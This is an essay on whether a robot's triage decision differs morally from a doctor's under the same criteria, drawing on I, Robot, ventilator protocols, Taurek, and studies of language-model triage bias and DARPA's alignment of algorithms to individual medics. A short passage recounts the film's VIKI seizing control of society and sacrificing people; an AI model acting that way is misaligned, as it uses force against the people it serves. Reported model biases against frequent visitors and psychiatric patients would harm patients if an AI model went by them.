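# Robots, Doctors and Triage: Does It Matter Who Decides When the Criteria Are the Same?

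## The same triage decision made by a doctor and by a robot

Triage means ranking patients for treatment when rescuers or hospitals cannot treat them all in time or with the resources they have. It usually determines who waits, and in the worst cases who dies so that someone else can live. Doctors and nurses triage patients using published criteria, and software has begun to take part. Philosophers and doctors therefore ask whether the decision is morally different when a machine makes it using the same criteria as a doctor.

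A much-discussed example comes from the film *I, Robot* (2004). Detective Del Spooner distrusts robots because of an accident in which his car and another plunged into a river. A robot jumped in but could rescue only one person, Spooner or Sarah, a girl in the other car. According to The Daily Beast's *Can Robots Make Moral Decisions?*, Spooner screamed at the robot to save the girl. The robot pulled him out instead and Sarah drowned, because it had calculated that he had a 45% chance of survival and she had 11%. KDnuggets' *Asimov’s 4th Law of Robotics* reprints the conversation in which Spooner tells this story to a roboticist, Susan Calvin. He grants that he was the logical choice but objects, "11% is more than enough. A human being would have known that."

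Spooner thinks the robot saved the wrong person and that a human would have saved the right one. Doctors' own triage criteria give little support to either claim.

### How doctors rank patients

The French army surgeon Dominique-Jean Larrey gave triage its modern form in the 1790s. Armies had always sorted their wounded, as Basu (2026) points out in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*. Larrey's innovation was to start with the most dangerously hurt "without regard to rank or distinction". Emergency departments still work roughly this way. In many American hospitals, a nurse rates each new arrival on the five-level Emergency Severity Index, and the most urgent patients go in first while the others wait and are treated later.

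Larrey's rule of treating the most dangerously wounded first fails when some patients will get no treatment. After an explosion or a train crash, responders have perhaps a minute for each casualty. They check whether the person can walk, is breathing, has a pulse and can follow a simple instruction, and then tag them for immediate treatment, later treatment, minor care or none for the time being. People whose injuries will probably kill them even with care wait until last, because the time one of them would take could save several others. Responders still consider need, but they rank people by how much treatment can help them.

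Intensive care units have a finer measure for the same purpose, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA). It combines the state of six systems (brain, lungs, heart and circulation, blood, liver and kidneys) into one score from 0 to 24. A higher score means worse organ failure and a greater risk of death. *How Common SOFA and Ventilator Time Trial Criteria Would Have Performed During the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes how heavily New York's plan for rationing ventilators (the machines that breathe for patients who cannot) relies on this score.

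That plan is the New York State Task Force on Life and the Law's *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015). *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic* (Han and Koch, 2020) describes its three steps. A triage officer or committee first excludes patients with conditions that cause near-immediate death even with aggressive treatment. The officer then sorts the remaining patients by SOFA score. Patients scoring below 7 get the highest access to a ventilator, and those scoring 8 to 11 get intermediate access. After 48 hours and again after 120 hours, the officer checks whether each patient on a ventilator has improved enough to keep it. If clinical evidence doesn't distinguish between candidates, ventilators are allocated by lottery. The Task Force rejected first come, first served because it would penalise people who lack reliable transport or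 who delay going to hospital because they distrust it.

New York's officers consider only the chance of surviving the present illness. The University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources During a Public Health Emergency* (2020), a model policy for hospitals from the first months of COVID-19, also considers how long the patient is likely to live afterwards. A patient receives 1 point for a SOFA score below 6, 2 points for 6 to 8, 3 points for 9 to 11, and 4 points for 12 or more. Doctors add 2 points if the patient will probably die within five years even after successful treatment, and 4 points if death is likely within one year. The lowest total has the highest priority. A patient with a SOFA score of 10 and no other serious disease therefore ties, at 3 points, with a patient who has a SOFA score of 5 and an illness that will probably kill her in four years. The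 officer breaks the tie by age band (12–40, 41–60, 61–75 and over 75), with the younger band first. The policy also recommends some priority for people vital to the medical response. The last resort is again a lottery.

Under both plans, someone other than the patient's own doctor makes the decision. In New York, the attending physician examines the patient and sends the data to a triage officer, who decides without any direct contact with the patient. Pittsburgh's officer may assess patients in person but must not be the doctor treating them. The stated reasons are to keep the decision objective, to avoid a conflict between the treating doctor's commitments, and to spare that doctor the distress of having to choose. NCHA's *North Carolina Protocol for Allocating Scarce Inpatient Critical Care Resources* (2020) gives the same three reasons. Pittsburgh's officers also must not use any principle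 or belief from outside the document. A human triage officer who does the job properly already follows a fixed rule, often for a patient she has never met.

These protocols have rarely been used. Han and Koch reported that by July 2020 no state or hospital had officially used SOFA to allocate ventilators in the pandemic. New York's checks at 48 and 120 hours were also poorly suited to COVID-19, because patients on ventilators needed them for a median of 10 to 14 days. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (2021), Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues counted 26 American states with guidelines for scarce resources and observed that experts had based them on opinion rather than data. They then used a computer to derive a new rule from the records of 807 COVID-19 patients at a New York hospital. In simulated shortages, this rule cut excess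 deaths by up to 25% compared with New York's rule, partly because it excluded fewer patients. A simulation on one hospital's patients is weak evidence that the new rule is better. But the study shows that many official guidelines are simple enough to fit on a small decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, and a machine could run most of such a tree today.

### The film's numbers under different criteria

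New York's criterion is the chance of surviving the emergency, which clearly favors Spooner, at 0.45 against the girl's 0.11. Both would have died without a rescuer, so these figures also measure how much a rescue attempt would have raised each one's chance of survival. Someone would have to give the girl's life about 4.1 times the weight of Spooner's to reverse the choice (0.45/0.11 ≈ 4.1).

Her youth is the obvious reason to give her more weight. The philosopher Grau (2011), in *There Is No “I” in “Robot”*, uses the film to explore what kind of morality a machine should have, and one of his readings of Spooner's anger is that the robot miscalculated. On this reading, the years the girl had ahead of her could outweigh her lower chance of survival. The film does not give either life expectancy, but if Spooner has 45 years ahead of him and the girl has 70, his expected life-years are 0.45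 × 45, or 20.3, and hers are 0.11 × 70, or 7.7. She would need about 184 years ahead of her to match his total. Grau adds that she may have had more joy to come, and more people to mourn her, than a grumpy detective with few friends. He finds this reading a stretch, and a triage officer could not use it under New York's guidelines, which rule out perceived quality of life and standing in the community as grounds for a decision.

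Priority to the young can also rest on how little life they have had, rather than how many years they have left. The Pittsburgh policy appeals to an equal opportunity to pass through the stages of life, from childhood to old age, which gives the girl the stronger claim because she has had the least life so far. If a rescuer put this principle first, the girl would be saved even if her chance of survival were 2% instead of 11%. Neither the New York nor the Pittsburgh doctors put it first. New York's officers may prefer a patient of 17 or younger only when the two patients' chances are equal or nearly so, and Pittsburgh's officers consider age only to break a tie. Chances of 11% and 45% are too far apart for either rule to apply. Even in a tie, Pittsburgh's age bands might not help her. Most accounts give the girl's age as 12, though KDnuggets gives it as 10. At 12 she would share the youngest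 band with any man of 40 or under, and the hospital might have to draw lots.

Some philosophers would have drawn lots from the start. In "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977), John Taurek imagined a drug that could save either one man, David, who needs all of it, or five other people, who need a fifth each. Most people would save the five, but Taurek would toss a coin. In *A New Taurek Problem*, Hirose attributes this choice to Taurek's beliefs that there is no impersonal standpoint from which the five deaths add up to a greater loss, that nobody has a duty to save the five, and that a rescuer should show each person equal and positive respect. Pomona College course notes explain Taurek's contrast between people and objects with a burning museum, where you would save as many equally valuable paintings as you could carry because their values add up. Taurek denied that people's losses add up in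 this way. The notes also record a student's reply that a fire that kills everyone is worse than one that kills a single person, and most critics of Taurek start from some version of that thought.

In the river case, the choice is between two people with different odds of survival, so the dispute over numbers does not apply directly. Lawlor (2006), in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, extends the argument to this kind of case. He holds that both numbers and giving people an equal chance matter, so neither "always save more" nor "always toss a coin" is right. Rivera-López (2008), in *Probabilities in tragic choices*, argues that cases with unequal odds have the same structure as cases with unequal numbers, and finds some version of consequentialism (judging acts by their results) the more promising answer. Everyone can agree that odds matter when only one person is in danger. A rescuer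 who could give the girl a 45% chance but chose to give her 11% would wrong her. The disagreement starts when the better odds belong to somebody else, because the man's 45% chance does not help the girl, whose only chance is 11%.

Equal treatment could mean an equal chance of a rescue attempt or an equal chance of survival. A fair coin gives both people an equal chance of a rescue attempt, so Spooner survives with probability 0.5 × 0.45, or 22.5%, and the girl with probability 5.5%. To give them an equal chance of survival, the coin must favour the girl. Bradley attributes to Taurek a principle of this kind, by which each person should get the greatest chance of survival that everyone else can have too. With the film's numbers, the robot would have to go for the girl about four times in five, and each of them would survive with a probability of about 8.8%. The chance that either of them survives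 falls from 45% under the robot's rule to 28% with the fair coin and less than 18% with the weighted one.

| Criterion | Spooner | Girl | Whom to rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival if rescued | 45% | 11% | Spooner |
| Expected life-years (45 and 70 years assumed) | 20.3 | 7.7 | Spooner |
| Youngest first | older | younger | The girl |
| Fair coin (resulting chance of survival) | 22.5% | 5.5% | Either, by lot |
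| Equal chance of survival | 8.8% | 8.8% | The girl, about four times in five |

Reasonable people defend each of these criteria. The robot's choice follows from the one that the doctors in New York put first.

### Not rescuing, reallocating and killing

To "sacrifice one person to save another" can describe very different acts. In the river, the robot failed to rescue the girl. The water killed her, and the robot did not make her position worse. When two patients arrive and one ventilator is free, the patient who goes without is in the girl's position. Triage ethics permits this if the rescuer cannot save both and has a defensible way of choosing. The hospital still owes care to the patient who goes without. Pittsburgh's policy provides for intensive symptom relief and daily reassessment in case a place opens up.

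Reallocation means taking a life-saving resource from one patient to give it to another. *Allocation of Ventilators in a Public Health Disaster* (Powell, Christ and Birkhead, 2008) describes an early proposal by a New York state workgroup under which hospitals would both withhold and withdraw ventilators. The Pittsburgh policy defends reallocation on the grounds that fewer people would survive overall if patients who will probably die could keep a ventilator indefinitely, and that protecting whoever is already on one would make survival depend on when a person fell ill.

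The same policy acknowledges that withdrawal causes "heightened moral concern" and requires more clinical judgement than a first allocation. Families can challenge a first allocation only by claiming an error in the score or the tie-breaker, but they can appeal a withdrawal to an independent committee of at least three people. Under AHMC Health's *Crisis Care Continuum Guidelines* (2021), a committee reviews every assessment that might lead to a reallocation.

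These plans also allow less reallocation than the word suggests. In New York, an officer may not compare one patient with another, and may never consider removing the ventilator from a patient who has the highest priority and is improving. Pittsburgh's officers withdraw treatment from patients who are getting substantially worse, and only when others are waiting. Neither plan lets an officer take a ventilator from someone with a 45% chance of survival because someone with a 60% chance has just arrived. The ethical dispute is about whether withdrawing a ventilator is worse than never providing it. Defenders of reallocation say it is not, because the disease kills the patient either way. Opponents answer that this patient was relying on the treatment, may want it to continue and might have lived. In ordinary intensive care, doctors stop a ventilator because the patient refuses it or no longer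 benefits from it, not because someone else needs it.

Killing one patient to benefit others is not triage, even if more people survive. Grau gives the standard example of a doctor who cuts up one healthy, lonely man and uses his organs to save five people. A simple utilitarian, who wants the greatest total happiness, seems to have to approve, but no triage protocol permits it. Two patients in respiratory failure both need a machine that belongs to neither of them, but the five need the healthy man's own organs, and he was not competing with them for anything.

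In *I, Robot*, the robot in the river leaves one person unrescued. Later, a central computer, VIKI, sends robots to seize control of human society and explains that some humans must be sacrificed to protect humanity. The film does not remark on the difference between these acts. A viewer who sees VIKI's plan as the natural end of the river robot's reasoning has moved from a choice that hospital protocols allow to the use of force against people who were in no danger until the robots arrived.

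### The parity claim and the matched pair

The parity claim is that if a doctor may make a decision on certain criteria, a machine may equally make it on the same criteria. Because the claim is conditional, it can be true even if the criteria are bad or no existing machine can apply them. It does not permit a machine to harvest organs, since doctors are not permitted to do so either. MacIntosh, a philosopher who wants to automate the administration and enforcement of law as far as possible, comes close to this claim. He argues that deploying a robot differs little, ethically, from sending a soldier into battle or a police officer on patrol, because in each case we hand a task to an agent we do not directly control.

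The case for parity is that facts about the patients and the number of ventilators determine which patient should get one, whether a doctor or a robot assesses those facts. If the reasons are good enough for the patient who is refused a ventilator when a doctor acts on them, they should be good enough when a robot does.

Against this, it sometimes matters who acts even when the act is the same. A judge may send a thief to prison for two years, but a neighbour who locks him in a cellar for the same two years commits a crime, even after a careful reading of the same law. In triage, the Pittsburgh and North Carolina policies recommend against letting the treating doctor make the final decision, though she would use the same scoring sheet as the triage officer and might well arrive at the same number. These policies evidently rest on the view that sound criteria are not enough. The reasons behind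 them give little support to an objection to machines, however, because a machine in the officer's place has no patient of its own to be loyal to, and nobody expects it to be distressed by the decision afterwards. The precedent therefore shows that the identity of the decider can matter, but leaves open whether it matters that the decider is a machine.

A matched pair of cases can test whether it matters who makes a triage decision. The patients, facts, criteria and outcome are the same in both cases, but a doctor decides one and a robot decides the other. If an objection to the robot's decision applies equally to the doctor's, it is an objection to the criteria, or to triage itself, and replacing the robot with a doctor will not answer it. If the objection applies only to the robot's decision, then it does matter who decides, and the objector still has to explain what the difference is.

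The river scene looks like half of such a pair. The other half would show a human diver who has the same readings, hears the same shouts and also rescues Spooner, but the film never includes it. Spooner instead compares the robot that saved him with an imaginary human who would have saved the girl. Because both the decider and the decision differ, we can't tell which one he objects to.

His own request makes matters worse. A conscious adult can normally refuse treatment, and when Spooner shouts "save her" he seems to give up his claim on the rescuer. With Spooner out of the running, the robot would no longer be choosing between 45% and 11%. It would be choosing between an 11% chance for the girl and nothing for her, and then 11% really is more than enough. A human diver who dragged him out against his will would have the same question to answer. (A diver might reply that a man in a sinking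 car is in no state to make a considered refusal. The robot could use the same defence.)

The robot's programming does not settle the point. Mukerji's *Why moral philosophers should watch sci-fi movies* sets out the Three Laws of Robotics that govern the film's robots, two of which matter here. The First Law forbids a robot to harm a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. In the river, the robot will let somebody come to harm whatever it does. A duty to rescue everyone needs a criterion for choosing in such cases, and the First Law contains none. One could argue that Spooner's order should therefore have decided the matter. The Daily Beast describes the same gap in a real robot, which a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory programmed to push stand-ins for humans out of danger. It succeeded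 with one, but with two in danger at once, it wavered in 42% of the trials and lost both.

Many viewers may reject the criterion because they think a child comes first, whoever else is in the water. TIME's *ROBOT* (2007) similarly describes Spooner's view as one about the honourable choice. Grau suspects that Spooner objects to the calculation itself, and connects this with a remark by the philosopher Bernard Williams about a man who can save either his wife or a stranger. If the man stops to consider whether morality permits him to prefer his wife, Williams wrote, he has had "one thought too many". But Williams's case depends on the marriage, and the girl was a stranger to everyone at the scene. People also make such calculations. The triage officer in Pittsburgh adds up points, and it is her duty to do so. Anyone who finds the calculation offensive at the river should therefore find it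 offensive in the hospital too.

The human diver would also have had less information than the robot, which read vital signs and estimated the chances of survival at 45% for the man and 11% for the child. In cold, dark water, the diver would have seen only a man and a child. He might well have tried to save the child, and nobody would have blamed him. Spooner does not ask whether the diver should still have tried to save her if he had known the robot's figures. Surveys and experiments that hold the decision constant and vary only the decider give a better idea of public opinion than the film can.

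### Intrinsic and contingent concerns

Some objections seem to survive the matched-pair test because they apply to the machine and not to the doctor, but they disappear once engineers or hospitals fix a problem. For example, a triage system might misread the oxygen levels of patients with dark skin, or a hospital might install one and close its appeals office. These concerns are contingent because they hold only while machines or institutions fall short of a perfect match with a good doctor. An intrinsic concern would remain even if the match were perfect. Someone who believes that a dying person is owed a decision by a fellow human being, for example, would still object however accurate the machine became.

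Basu's objection is a clear example of the contingent kind. Software now often makes the first estimate of urgency in emergency departments, on nurse telephone lines and in patient portals. Basu objects when this software treats a patient's social identity, or her skill at describing her symptoms, as a sign of how ill she is. He does not object to triage software in general, since any system with limited capacity has to sort people.

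Contingent concerns can also count against the human. Basu cites an audit of more than 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments where staff used the Emergency Severity Index. Staff assigned the wrong level in 32.2% of cases. They usually rated the patient as too urgent, but in 3.3% of cases, about 176,000 people, they rated the patient as not urgent enough. They made this second error about 19% more often with Black patients than with white patients. Comparing a real machine with an ideal doctor, or real nurses with an ideal machine, exaggerates the faults of the real one.

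The reasons for keeping the treating doctor out of triage illustrate the difference between contingent and intrinsic objections. Worries about her objectivity and distress are contingent, because they would not apply to a doctor who was perfectly objective and untroubled by her choices. The conflict of commitments is intrinsic to her role, because even that doctor has taken on the care of one patient and must now weigh him against strangers. Anyone who wants to keep machines out of triage permanently needs a comparable objection, based on a feature that every machine decider would have and that would still count against it however much engineers improved it.

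### Decision support and autonomous decision

The parity claim concerns autonomous decisions, which take effect without a human making or confirming them, like the decision of the robot in the river. Most medical software instead offers decision support. It advises a human, who makes the decision, so comparing a doctor with such software means comparing two cases in which a doctor decides. An emergency physician quoted in the European Society for Emergency Medicine's *Doctors and nurses are better than AI at triaging patients* wants humans to keep making the decisions for now. She thinks that AI could speed up triage under the oversight of doctors and nurses but cannot replace trained staff, though she expects it to improve. Her objection depends on AI's current limits, so it does not count against the parity claim.

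In practice, the border between a doctor's decision and a robot's is hard to find. Pittsburgh's triage officer should complete a first assessment within 90 minutes of staff recognising that a patient will probably need intensive care. An assistant with a computer keeps the list of priorities up to date. The officer may not use principles from outside the document, and if a family appeals against a first allocation, her team recalculates the score. If software produced that score from the patient's records, she would still sign the decision and could still disagree on clinical grounds, for instance if she thought the estimate of life expectancy was wrong. But if she never disagreed, the system would be autonomous in practice, despite her signature and whatever the hospital's policy called it.

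## Can a machine be shown to use a doctor's criteria?

In a matched pair, the doctor and the machine use the same criteria by stipulation. A hospital has to find out whether a real machine uses the doctor's criteria before it can rely on the parity claim. "The same criteria" can mean at least five things, and some are much easier to check than others.

### Five meanings of "the same criteria"

In the weakest sense, a doctor and a machine use the same criteria if they follow the same written rule, as a machine does when it adds up Pittsburgh's points. But scoring requires judging whether a patient will probably die within five years, so a doctor and a machine with identical scoring sheets can reach different totals for the same patient.

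A stricter standard would also require the machine and the doctor to have the same information about the patient. New York's triage officer decides from data alone, so a machine could use exactly the same data. But a nurse at the door of an emergency department also notices how a man walks in and whether he seems to be playing down his pain, and much of this never reaches the record. The machine can also have information that the human lacks, as the robot did in the river.

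If the machine and the doctor use the same rule and information, one can test whether they make the same choices on past cases. Researchers collect cases with known answers and count how often the machine's answers match. A stricter test is whether the machine and the doctor use the same weights, since they can reach the same answers in different ways. Both must then give the same importance to survival, age and any other factor, and trade one factor against another at the same rate.

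In the most demanding sense, a machine uses a doctor's criteria only if it would make the same choices as the doctor in cases nobody foresaw. Suppose a woman arrives with the ventilator she has used at home for years, and the people who wrote the protocol never considered whether a hospital may give it to someone else. Two doctors who trained together might well agree about her, but the machine's past cases provide no evidence of what it would do.

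### Two deciders who part on a new case

An invented example shows how little a record of agreement can prove. A doctor and a machine each score two patients and choose the one with the higher score. The score is the patient's chance of survival in percentage points, plus points for each year of life the patient could expect afterwards. The doctor adds 0.2 points per year and the machine adds 1. Nobody has written these weights down, so the hospital sees only the choices.

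| Case | Patient A | Patient B | Doctor's scores (A, B) | Machine's scores (A, B) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past case 1 | 70%, 40 years | 40%, 30 years | 78, 46 | 110, 70 | Both choose A |
| Past case 2 | 60%, 20 years | 30%, 35 years | 64, 37 | 80, 65 | Both choose A |
| Past case 3 | 50%, 30 years | 45%, 10 years | 56, 47 | 80, 55 | Both choose A |
| New case | 55%, 10 years | 40%, 45 years | 57, 49 | 65, 85 | Doctor A, machine B |

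In past cases 1 and 3, patient A does better on both criteria, so any sensible weights favour her. Only past case 2 tests the weights. Patient A leads by 30 points of survival and patient B by 15 years, so anyone who values a year at less than 2 points chooses A. In the new case, A leads by 15 points and B by 35 years, so the choice switches from A to B at 15/35, or about 0.43 points per year. Any weight between 0.43 and 2 therefore fits all the past cases but leads to the opposite choice from the doctor's in the new one.

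Adding a thousand more cases would not help if one patient in each had the stronger claim on every criterion. A useful test needs close calls, but the right answer is hardest to determine in those cases.

### Tests with an answer key

The first tests of language models (the text-producing programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) avoided this difficulty by using cases with an agreed answer. *TRIAGE* (Kirch, Hebenstreit and Samwald, 2024) used 87 patient descriptions from materials for training medical staff to respond to mass-casualty incidents. Six models had to sort each patient into one of four groups: immediate, delayed, minor or expected to die. Every model except Mistral consistently scored above the 25% expected from guessing, even with prompts designed to make the models misbehave.

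The models did best when the task was worded neutrally. Instructions to reason as a utilitarian or from moral duties made several of them less accurate. The commercial models mostly erred by giving patients too many resources, and the two open models by giving them too few. Kirch and colleagues consider giving too few the more serious mistake. That is fair for a single patient, but in a mass-casualty incident, resources wasted on one patient are unavailable to another.

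HealthDay's *Large Language Models May Aid Emergency Department Triage* (2024) describes another test from that year, in which researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, gave a model 10,000 pairs of emergency visits. The model picked the more urgent patient in 89% of pairs, according to Healthcare Dive, and did about as well as a physician on a smaller set.

Developers have since replaced all these models, but a test of six later ones shows a problem that an answer key can miss. In *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict* (2026), each model chose 200 times between a patient with ringing in the ear and a patient with an injured hand. Five of the six favoured the patient with ringing in the ear, though GPT did so in only 121 runs and Qwen in 199. Yet when Qwen ranked ten complaints, it put the hand injury above the ringing. The researchers suggest that a long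 list leads the model to use broad rules of thumb, while a pair leads it to consider what might be causing a symptom, such as a neurological problem behind the ringing.

No fixed set of weights produces both of Qwen's answers, so anyone comparing its weights with a doctor's would first have to know whether the doctor was choosing between two patients or ten.

### Age and drinking in the choice of a kidney patient

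In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) looked for the weights directly. They gave nine language models pairs of imaginary patients from earlier studies in which people had decided who should get a single available kidney. In the first 14 pairs, the patients differed only in age, number of drinks a day and number of dependants. When only age or only drinking differed, the models usually agreed with the human majority, which preferred the younger patient and the lighter drinker. They agreed less reliably on dependants. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, preferred patients with fewer.

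Models and people differed more when the factors conflicted. The next experiment used eight patient profiles. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and was otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. The 289 human participants had judged all 28 pairs, so the researchers could rank the profiles by how often each one won. Every model agreed with people about the top two and the bottom two. For the four in between, people generally put age before drinking, while many models did the reverse.

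Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the rare drinker over the frequent drinker, whatever their ages and health, and two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. People generally favoured the young, but might choose a 70-year-old over a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer. Philosophers call the models' rigid pattern a lexical ordering because it works like a dictionary, in which the second letter counts only when the first letters match. This is not a fault in itself, and Pittsburgh's policy has the same form, since its officers consider age only when patients' points are equal. But a machine that always puts drinking first does not share the criteria of the people in the study, even if it agrees with them about most pairs of patients.

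The models also rarely flipped a coin when given the option, while people did so across the whole range of cases. Replacing the coin with an answer such as "I need more information" made little difference for most of the models. A machine that always prefers one patient to another would depart from the New York and Pittsburgh plans, which both fall back on a lottery.

These results do not show how much the models differ from doctors. The participants were survey respondents, mostly from Western countries, and the pairs left out the medical matching and regulations that govern real transplants. The models are also old. Across the 14 pairs, 17.3% of human answers went against the majority, compared with between 0.2% and 6.2% for the models in the researchers' table. This difference is easy to misread because the human figure comes from many people, while each model's figure comes from one system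 answering 60 times. A single doctor with settled views would also answer consistently. Dickerson and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a hospital would consult one model repeatedly.

Further training brought the models closer to people, but not close enough. The researchers took 132 people who had each judged 40 pairs, trained four small models on 30 of each person's choices, and tested them on the other 10. The best model's accuracy rose from 58% to 77%, about the same as a simple decision tree fitted to the same data. When flipping a coin was an option, the trained models learned to use it, but in the wrong cases. Over 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and the models made a choice in over 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

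### One added detail in a patient's record

A tester can find a weight that should not be there, without knowing all the right weights, by changing one detail in a patient's record and seeing whether the decision changes. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes a large study of this kind by Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Texas. They used real emergency records from two American hospitals to pair patients who looked equally ill on arrival. Only one patient in each pair later got worse. When given neutral clinical information, the models picked out the patient who got worse much more often than they would have by chance.

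The researchers then added a single detail to that patient's summary, testing 18 kinds of detail in 221,556 comparisons. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department made every model more likely to choose the wrong patient, and reversed a correct choice in up to 9.4% of comparisons. Mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies reversed a correct choice in up to 9.5%. Stigmatising wording caused more harm than neutral wording of the same fact, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Adding the patient's race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harm.

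That last result does not show that the models are free of social bias. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) tested 32 indirect signals, each in a favourable and an unfavourable version, and reports that models discriminated through them. A model can ignore a patient's stated race and still respond to details associated with it. The effect in Jarrett's study also varied widely in size between models, and comparing pairs is easier than managing a full waiting room. There is therefore a strong case for testing each model separately against what happened to real patients.

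The study also raises the question of which doctors the machine should resemble. Staff too take patients less seriously when a record labels them as frequent visitors or psychiatric cases, and the researchers suggest that the models learned this bias from clinical language. A model with the bias may therefore decide more like actual emergency doctors than a model without it. But no triage protocol puts frequent visitors last, and few doctors would defend doing so. The parity claim concerns criteria that a doctor may permissibly use, so a machine that copies the habits of real staff, including the ones they would disown, does not meet that condition.

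### A triage rule that people can read

Testers have to infer from a language model's choices how much weight it gives each criterion, but anyone can read the weights in a decision tree. Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues, whose ventilator rule cut excess deaths in simulations, chose a decision tree because they think the public should be able to debate a triage rule before anyone uses it. For instance, age strongly predicts whether a COVID-19 patient will survive, but ethicists disagree about whether triage officers may consider it. If a tree uses age, the public can see that and debate whether it should.

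Grand-Clément and colleagues assign each patient to one of a limited number of health states, which may combine vital signs, laboratory results and other illnesses. At each check, their rule, which does not copy doctors' decisions, assigns an action, such as keeping or withdrawing the ventilator. They use records of past patients to estimate how likely each next state is after that action. The final states are alive and dead. They give each state and action a numerical penalty, which they adjust for the shortage because a ventilator in use is unavailable to anyone else.

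Suppose, using invented numbers, that a death carries a penalty of 1 and each further period on a ventilator carries a penalty of 0.3. An improving patient has a 30% chance of dying if she keeps the ventilator and a 90% chance if she loses it. The expected penalty is 0.3 + 0.3, or 0.6, for keeping it and 0.9 for withdrawing it, so she keeps it. A patient who is getting worse has an 85% chance of dying with the ventilator and a 95% chance without it. The expected penalty is 0.85 + 0.3, or 1.15, for keeping it and 0.95 for withdrawing it, so he loses it. The computer starts with the last check, finds the action with the lowest expected penalty for each state, and works backwards to the first check.

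A tree adds the restriction that patients who give the same answers to its questions must get the same treatment. The computer therefore looks for questions that sort patients into groups for which one action works well. The best action for a group depends on who is in it, so the best tree can change with the mix of patients, and a tree learned in one hospital may not suit another.

The moral assumptions are in the penalties. In the example, if the penalty for occupying a ventilator were less than 0.1, the patient who is getting worse would keep his. Patient data can't settle how large that penalty should be, but doctors and ethicists can see it and argue about it.

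They can also compare the finished tree with an official guideline, branch by branch, and find every difference without running any test cases. For a fixed written rule, this shows whether the weights are the same. It does not show whether the tree gives the right answer for the woman with her own ventilator, because the tree contains only the questions its designers put in it.

### The range of doctors' criteria

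Doctors disagree with one another, so a defender of machines can reply that "a doctor's criteria" refers to a range of criteria, and that a machine need only fall within that range. If two experienced doctors agree on 80% of difficult pairs, it would be unreasonable to reject a machine for agreeing with each of them on only 80%.

The reply is right that a fair test should compare the machine's disagreements with doctors to doctors' disagreements with each other. But a machine can be within the human range on each factor and still combine the factors in a way that falls outside it. Many models in the kidney study shared people's preferences for younger patients and lighter drinkers but ranked those preferences differently. The human range includes doctors who are careless or prejudiced. It is also narrower where a protocol applies, because two Pittsburgh officers may estimate a patient's life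 expectancy differently but must award points by the same table.

DARPA, the American military's research agency, has built its In the Moment programme around expert disagreement. In announcing it, DARPA (2022) gave the example of two seasoned military leaders who choose differently in the same situation. The programme's manager, Matt Turek, described difficult decisions as those on which trusted decision-makers disagree and no correct answer exists (DARPA, 2023). The researchers therefore try to match an algorithm to a particular person, and in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, Turek (2024) proposes a numerical score for the match.

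The first step is to measure how the person decides. In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) give medics short scenarios, each meant to bring out one trait. A medic who cares most about the number of lives saved may treat several moderately injured people before one who is severely wounded, while another medic may do the reverse. The researchers record each trait as a spread of answers rather than a single number, because people don't always make the same choice. They estimated that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 questions per person for each scenario, but they used fewer and filled the gaps with statistical smoothing.

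The next step is to steer the algorithm. According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, an account by one of the programme's contractors, a language model rates how strongly each option expresses each trait. A simple calculation then picks the option nearest to the target person's profile. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief and the person who tried to stop him are both hurt, and the thief's injuries are worse. The unadjusted system treats the thief first. With the setting for "moral desert" turned up, it treats the other person first because he has more "moral merit".

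Cohn and colleagues compare the human's spread of answers with the algorithm's using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two spreads are identical. Identical spreads do not guarantee identical decisions. Suppose a medic puts her own unit first in half of the cases, and an algorithm does so in the other half. Their spreads match, yet they disagree in every case. The trained kidney models had a similar fault when they learned to decide some pairs by coin flip but did so for the wrong pairs.

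The most recent results come from undated slides by the programme's evaluation team. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, covers 64 military medical staff, mostly combat medics. The team measured four traits: how much someone ranks patients by their blame for the situation, favours their own unit, and protects their own safety, and whether they stay with current patients or search for more. Adjusted algorithms matched their human targets better than unadjusted ones on all four traits, and the improvement was larger than the variation among the humans. An unadjusted model may therefore differ from a given medic more than her colleagues do.

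Participants also trusted an algorithm more when its decisions resembled their own, but the correlation was weak (0.23), with similarity accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust. Participants who delegated chose the adjusted algorithm over the unadjusted one in 85% of forced choices, which equals the target Kitware gives for the second phase of the programme. That phase aims for autonomous decisions without a human in the loop, rather than decision support.

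A medic's forced choice between two algorithms does not show that she would delegate a decision she could make herself. In related trials in October 2025, British military scientists had medics review decisions they believed a lead medic had made. The medics learned only afterwards that the decisions were an AI's. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* (March 2026) describes the design but gives no findings.

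In the Moment can show that a machine uses a particular person's criteria, but not whether that person should use them. A medic who favours her own unit, for example, departs from Larrey's principle of impartiality. An algorithm that matches her departs from it too, and she may trust it more for that reason.

### What a test of sameness can establish

If a machine disagreed with a panel of doctors in 1% of cases, it would have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of agreeing with them on all 300 cases in a test. A hospital whose machine does agree on all 300 can be fairly confident that its true rate of disagreement is below 1%. A rate just below 1% would still mean almost 100 disagreements in 10,000 decisions. If the machine agreed on all of 3,000 test cases, the hospital could be equally confident that there would be fewer than about 10.

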